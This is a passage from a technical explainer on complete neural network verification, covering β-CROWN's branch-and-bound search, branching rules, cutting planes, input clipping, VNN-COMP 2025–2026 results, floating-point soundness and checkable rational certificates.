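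The result changes if the verifier recomputes the intervals. In the "on" case, x₁ lies in [0, 1], so z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 2]. The upper side of each triangle is now 2(z + 1)/3, and the margin is at least

c − (4x₁ + 4)/3 + x₁ = c − 4/3 − x₁/3,

whose minimum is c − 5/3. In the "off" case, z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 1], the upper sides are (z + 2)/3, and the bound is c − 4/3. With c = 1.7, the two bounds are about 0.03 and 0.37, which completes the proof after three bounds.

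A verifier can also stop early and return the lowest bound among its current cases, which is valid for the whole region. After this one split, that bound is c − 5/3, already above the convex relaxation barrier of c − 2. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that its search, stopped early in this way, verified more images than a semidefinite verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

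Some verifiers split the input box instead of a neuron. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs. In the small network, splitting the third neuron is the same as splitting the box at x₁ = 0, because z₃ = x₁.

### Why the search is complete, and why it can be slow

Once the verifier has fixed the phase of every unstable neuron, the LP is exact, so solving it proves the property for that case, finds a violation, or shows that no input fits those phases. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ such cases, so the search always ends.

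It may need a large share of them, even for a property that is easy to prove another way. Suppose a network consists of m copies of the small network with c = 1.5, each with its own two inputs, and its margin is the sum of the copies' margins. Each copy has a true minimum margin of 0.5, so the property holds. But the triangle LP gives −0.5 for every copy in which no neuron has been split.

Splitting neurons in one copy can't raise that copy's bound above 1.5, since every phase pattern allows the input (0, 0), where the margin is 1.5. If a case has splits in s copies, its bound is therefore at most

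1.5s − 0.5(m − s) = 2s − 0.5m.

This is positive only if s is greater than m/4. With 100 copies, every proved case needs at least 26 splits, so the search produces at least 2²⁶ cases, or about 67 million, for a network of 300 neurons. A person would prove each copy separately and add up the results.

### Many cheap bounds instead of a few exact ones

A looser bound makes the search tree deeper. If a faster method needs d extra splits on every branch, it has to bound about 2ᵈ times as many cases. A method that is a thousand times faster per case can therefore add about ten levels before it loses its speed advantage.

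Bound propagation and the Lagrangian duals get much of this speed from running on GPUs. All the cases share weight matrices and differ only in their intervals, phases and multipliers, so a GPU can bound hundreds or thousands of them in one batch. Wang and colleagues note that LP solvers are hard to run this way.

The verifier can also start each child case from its parent's multipliers. The child allows only a subset of its parent's points, so these multipliers give it a dual bound at least as high as the parent's, and the verifier needs only a few ascent steps per case. An LP solver can also restart from the parent's solution, but it still handles the cases mostly one by one.

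### How β-CROWN prices the splits

When a verifier fixes a neuron as "off", the backward pass of CROWN and α-CROWN ignores the limit that z ≤ 0 puts on the inputs. This loosens the bound and can leave the search with no neurons to split and no answer. Suppose the verifier has fixed the small network's first two neurons as on and the third as off. Only the input (0, 0) fits these phases, and the margin there is c. But the pass computes c − 2x₁ and minimises it over the whole box, which gives c − 2. With c = 1.7 the bound is −0.3, and no neuron is left to split. Earlier verifiers of this kind needed an LP solver to settle such cases.

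Wang and colleagues add a Lagrangian multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. For an "on" neuron they add −βz to the margin, and for an "off" neuron they add βz. Every input that belongs to the case makes these terms zero or negative, so they can only lower the margin, and the result is still a valid lower bound. In the backward pass, only one line changes for each fixed neuron. If h is the coefficient of the neuron's output, the coefficient of z becomes

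h − β for an "on" neuron and β for an "off" neuron.

In the stuck case, the third neuron adds βx₁, so the expression becomes c − (2 − β)x₁. Setting β = 2 gives the exact answer, c.

When only the third neuron is off, setting β = 1 raises the pass's bound from c − 3 to c − 2, the LP bound. This β is the same multiplier as the old slope α = 1, which shows how a multiplier passes from parent to child.

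Gradient ascent optimises the β and α values together. With fixed intermediate bounds, the best values give the same bound as the LP with split constraints. If no input fits the chosen phases, the ascent can raise the bound without limit, so the verifier discards the case without a separate feasibility check. Wang and colleagues report that their search was up to three orders of magnitude faster than LP-based branch and bound on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems.

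They also describe using the same multipliers to optimise the intermediate bounds, as α-CROWN can with its slopes. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, this takes too long in practice, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Implementations therefore usually compute the intermediate bounds once and keep them for the whole search.

### Choosing the neuron to split

The table gives the triangle LP's bounds for the two possible first splits of the small network. (The second neuron behaves like the first.)

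| Neuron split | Other intervals | "Off" case | "On" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | kept or recomputed | c − 1.5 | c − 2 |
| Third | kept | c − 2 | c − 2 |
| Third | recomputed | c − 4/3 | c − 5/3 |

The best neuron to split depends on whether the verifier recomputes the intervals afterward. Splitting the third neuron is useless if the verifier keeps the old intervals, but if it recomputes them, this is the only split that improves both resulting cases.

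BaBSR, a widely used branching rule, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, uses a backward pass to compute bounds for the cases each split would create, and picks the candidate that improves the bound most. It takes longer per split but can avoid a bad choice near the top of the tree, where a wasted split doubles all the work below it. Researchers have also trained graph neural networks to choose which neuron to split.

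Verifiers in 2026 still branch in different ways, according to the tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones, while CORA splits both at once. ACT draws on Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to explore the tree, and Bright lets researchers plug in their own branching rules. The competition doesn't compare branching rules within one verifier, so its results can't show which rule is best.

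### Adding cutting planes

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every real run but removes some of the impossible points that a relaxation allows. The inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is one for the small network. A verifier can price it in the same way as a split, by adding γ(a₁ + a₂ − x₁ − 1) to the margin with γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, the first two outputs cancel:

c − a₁ − a₂ + a₃ + (a₁ + a₂ − x₁ − 1) = c − 1 + a₃ − x₁.

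Since a₃ ≥ x₁, the bound is c − 1, the exact minimum, without any splits.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists two methods that add cutting planes to the verifier α,β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN (2022) extends bound propagation to general cutting planes, and BICCOS (2024) infers new cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search.

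A search can produce cuts. Let δ be 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, and suppose the verifier has proved the case "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off". No violation can then have δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, so every violation satisfies δ₁ ≤ δ₂. Unlike the previous cut, this one may exclude real runs, but only runs that satisfy the property. The verifier can use it in other parts of the tree, including cases where it hasn't split either neuron. A proved case with twenty splits gives a much weaker inequality, because it excludes only one combination of twenty phases.

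NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a related idea from SAT solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of phases leads to a contradiction, it records a logical clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

### Clipping the region

*Clip-and-Verify* reduces the looseness caused by frozen intermediate bounds. Each split gives a linear constraint on the inputs, either exactly or through the linear bounds that the backward pass has already computed. The property being verified gives another, because the verifier only needs to consider inputs whose margin could still be zero or negative.

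The faster version, relaxed clipping, uses a constraint to shrink the input box. For a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, it sets every input except xᵢ to the end of its range that makes the left side smallest, then solves for a new limit on xᵢ with one formula. The verifier then evaluates all the neurons' stored linear bounds over the smaller box, without a new backward pass.

In the small network, fixing the third neuron as off gives x₁ ≤ 0, which halves the box. Over the new box, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 1], the interval that raised the bound to c − 4/3. The property can also clip the box before any split. With c = 1.5 and slope 0, the backward pass gives a margin of at least −0.5 − x₁, so a violation requires x₁ ≥ −0.5. Ehlers's method, which uses the property to tighten bounds, gave the same limit by solving LPs.

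For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the paper reports that a full new pass takes about 10 seconds per case and the evaluation over a clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

Clipping to a box loses information when a constraint cuts diagonally. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 removes half of the small network's inputs, but each input can still reach both ends of its range, so the box stays the same. Complete clipping instead applies the constraint to each neuron directly. If a later neuron had the pre-activation x₁ + x₂/2, its upper limit over the box would be 1.5. With a multiplier β on the constraint, the limit becomes

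|1 − β| + |1/2 − β|,

which is 0.5 for any β between 1/2 and 1. That is the true maximum under the constraint.

With one constraint, the best β is either zero or a point where some input's coefficient changes sign, so sorting these points finds it exactly. With several constraints, the method improves one multiplier at a time. In the paper's comparison, a round of these updates took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations. The mean errors were similar, 0.00085 for the GPU method and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

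Clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% in the experiment where it helped most. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system.

### What verifiers solve in competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, usually a few minutes or less. Since 2025, faster answers have earned no extra points.

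α,β-CROWN won both recent editions. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95%. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. The two shares aren't a measure of progress, because the organisers changed the set of benchmarks. The totals also depend heavily on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances on text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share in 2026 was 91%.

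A new tool, Vibecheck, placed second in 2026 with 3,108 instances, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it.

They also entered a baseline called SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs (544 compared with 1,982). This gives a rough idea of how much verifiers gain from branching, though SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks.

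| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| CORA, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 152 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 |
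| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG-16, the largest network, with properties that allowed anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their instances remained unsolved. They contain softmax and other operations that are harder to relax than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a simple backward pass could verify.

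One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but no other tool confirmed them. The benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers also removed the images on which an attack succeeded. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or missing a counterexample, so its transformer results need an independent check.

The 3-SAT benchmark uses networks like those in the hardness proof. Four tools decided all 100 formulas, which have up to 100 variables. NP-completeness limits what any verifier can guarantee, but these random formulas were too small or too easy to make the search unmanageably large.

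Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 199 come from six image-classification benchmarks. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

The sixth benchmark tests networks trained to be easy to certify. Its designers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. They then chose 60 instances, favoring slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 in the competition.

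These timeouts make it hard to compare training methods. At a pixel change of 2/255, the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the narrower one 66.0%. But verification timed out on 14.3% of the wider network's properties and 6.6% of the narrower one's. If most of the undecided properties were true, the wider network could be more robust.

### What "exact" means on a computer

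A complete verifier is exact in real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. MIP solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. If a solver accepts δ = 10⁻⁶ as zero for a neuron's binary variable, and the neuron's upper limit is u = 10,000, the constraint a ≤ uδ allows a neuron that should be off to output up to 0.01. This kind of error enlarges the feasible set, so it can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof. The verifier can produce a false proof if it rounds an intermediate bound inward or a margin bound upward.

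The network itself also rounds when it runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts 10⁸ from 10⁸ before adding 1. Different hardware may add in a different order, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. On SoundnessBench, a set of networks with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported a violation in all 50 instances, while CORA reported proofs for 18 and NeuralSAT for 12. Across the regular track, the tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. These increases equal the numbers of reported proofs, so the tolerance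 probably determined whether those proofs were counted as wrong.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints is a poor solution because it changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the loosened one. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recomputed its output with fixed software. If the output fell short of violating the specification by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the result couldn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed software also rounds, so borderline cases still have no answer that is valid on every machine.

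### Proofs that another program can check

Lagrangian duality lets one trust a proof without trusting the verifier that found it. Any multipliers give a valid bound if those on inequalities have the right sign. One can therefore round the verifier's approximate multipliers to fractions, set any with the wrong sign to zero, and recompute the bound in exact arithmetic. The network's weights can be used exactly, because every floating-point number is a fraction. Rounding the multipliers may lower the bound slightly, but the recomputed bound has no numerical error.

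For a branch-and-bound proof, the certificate consists of the tree of splits and the multipliers for each final case. The checker confirms that every split has both of its cases, then recomputes the bounds. For the small network with c = 17/10, the tree has a single split on the third neuron. In the "off" case, β = 2/3 cancels x₁ and gives

17/10 − 4/3 = 11/30.

In the "on" case, β = 0 gives 17/10 − 5/3 = 1/30. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. The checker must also confirm the intervals these bounds use. For instance, z₁ ≤ 1 in the "off" case because x₁ + x₂ is at most x₂ when x₁ ≤ 0. If a case is infeasible, the certificate instead contains multipliers that combine the case's constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

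Two papers from 2025 develop this approach for ReLU networks, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* and Gokavarapu's *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. Their proofs about the encoding and the triangle justify the constraints that the multipliers apply to, so the checker only has to do arithmetic and can be a much smaller program than the verifier.

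Checking can still take a long time. A search with a million final cases needs a million sets of multipliers, and every intermediate bound needs its own justification. The fractions also get longer with each layer, and exact arithmetic on long fractions is far slower than a GPU's floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT instead accounts for rounding while it computes its bounds on a CPU, but users then have to trust PyRAT's code. Both recent competition reports list checkable proofs as a long-term goal, but VNN-COMP doesn't require them yet.

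A rational certificate also proves the property only for the network in real arithmetic. To cover the network as it runs, one must show that rounding can't change the margin by more than the certified bound. This is easy for the small network, because its bound of 1/30 is thousands of times larger than any rounding error that three neurons can cause in 32-bit arithmetic. A deep network needs its own error analysis, which may show that rounding error can exceed a bound just above zero.
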